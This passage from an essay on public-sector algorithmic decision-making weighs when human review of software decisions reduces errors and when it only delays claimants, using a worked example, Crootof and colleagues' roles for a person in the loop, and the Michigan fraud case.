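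The argument is incomplete because a reviewer who is less accurate than the system overall can still improve its decisions in selected cases. In the hypothetical office, the software is right 98% of the time. Suppose reviewers correct 80% of its errors but change 5% of the correct decisions they see.

| | No review | All 1,000 reviewed | Only the 65 flagged reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 0 | 16 | 12.8 |
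| New errors | 0 | 49 | 2.5 |
| Wrong decisions that take effect | 20 | 53 | about 10 |

The same people more than double the errors when they review everything and halve them when they review only the flagged cases. If *p* is the chance that a decision is wrong, *s* the share of errors reviewers correct and *f* the share of sound decisions they wrongly change, review reduces the number of errors when

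*p* > *f* ÷ (*f* + *s*)

Here the threshold is 0.05 ÷ 0.85, or about 6%. The average decision is below it, but the average flagged decision, at about 25%, is well above it. An office therefore cannot tell whether to let staff overrule the software if it knows only that the software outperforms them overall.

A reviewer may also have information that the software lacks. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse one has good reason to depart from the estimate, even if the software is more accurate than the doctor in nearly every other case.

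Green would have officials improve a system or stop using it if they don't trust it without frequent overrides or if it ignores something essential. This is right for a system with a general fault, but no designer can anticipate every fact about every patient. Green's own scheme leaves some room for combining people and software.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
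| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where rigorous research shows a benefit |

The scheme therefore favours issuing most decisions without waiting for a person when the benefit is rule-bound and the software is well tested. Green warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. Better review methods might strengthen the case for involving people. In some experiments, people worked better with an algorithm when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its advice, though this takes more of their time.

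### A test for any check

Before judging a check, an organisation has to know what it is for. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person in the loop may have:

- correcting errors and bias;
- taking over when the system breaks down;
- giving reasons for decisions;
- protecting the dignity of the people affected;
- taking responsibility;
- standing as proof that something has been done;
- slowing the process;
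- keeping a job;
- helping people use the system.

A reviewer who catches no errors may still do some of these well, but several can be done without delaying the decision. Helpline staff can explain a decision after the letter has gone out, and an organisation that wants to protect jobs can give staff more useful work than reviews that delay claims.

Whether a check meant to prevent harm justifies the wait depends on what it catches, what people lose by waiting, whether a later correction could undo the harm, and whether a faster check would catch as much. A check has become a brake if the people affected would be better off with a faster check or with none. In the invented office, a day's wait for all 1,000 decisions is a brake because the office would do better with no check. The wait for the 65 flagged decisions does far more good than harm, but it too becomes a brake if payments go out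 each evening and reviewers can finish reading the drafts before then. Claimants would then lose 650 units a day with no benefit. A manager who asked only whether the check was worthwhile would miss this.

In Michigan's fraud system, by contrast, a check before the agency took anyone's wages would have prevented a great many false accusations, and waiting would mainly have delayed the collection of money. The state later reversed about 44,000 cases and refunded $21 million, according to an Associated Press headline that Crootof and colleagues cite. The refunds could not make up for what families had to go without in the meantime, so the wait would have been justified. Investigating ten accusations chosen at random would have been much faster than reviewing every case, and about nine would have turned out to be wrong, which was reason enough to switch the system off.

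The test needs figures that many organisations don't have, and the critics disagree about what to do without them. Bagley wants lawmakers to be suspicious of every new procedure. Green would require an agency to publish evidence that both an algorithm and any human oversight of it work, then get public approval, before using the algorithm. Bagley might well see that as one more way for opponents to block a useful change.

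The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Green's procedure happens once for each system, while an approval gate delays every decision. If the office holds all 1,000 decisions for a day, claimants lose 10,000 units every working day that it uses the software. A single review before launch could take months and claimants could still lose less, provided a deadline keeps it from lasting years, as some reviews of federal rules have.

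The missing figures are often easy to obtain for a check already in use. The office can plant known errors among the flagged claims for a few weeks to see how many the reviewers catch, and record how long each claimant waits. Meanwhile, it is reasonable to let decisions go ahead if a later correction can undo nearly all the harm, and to hold those that could do serious permanent damage unless waiting is just as dangerous. The office should repeat the measurement whenever the software, the number of cases or the staff changes, because a check that suits a small system can delay a large one, as Waymo found when San Francisco's traffic lights went out.
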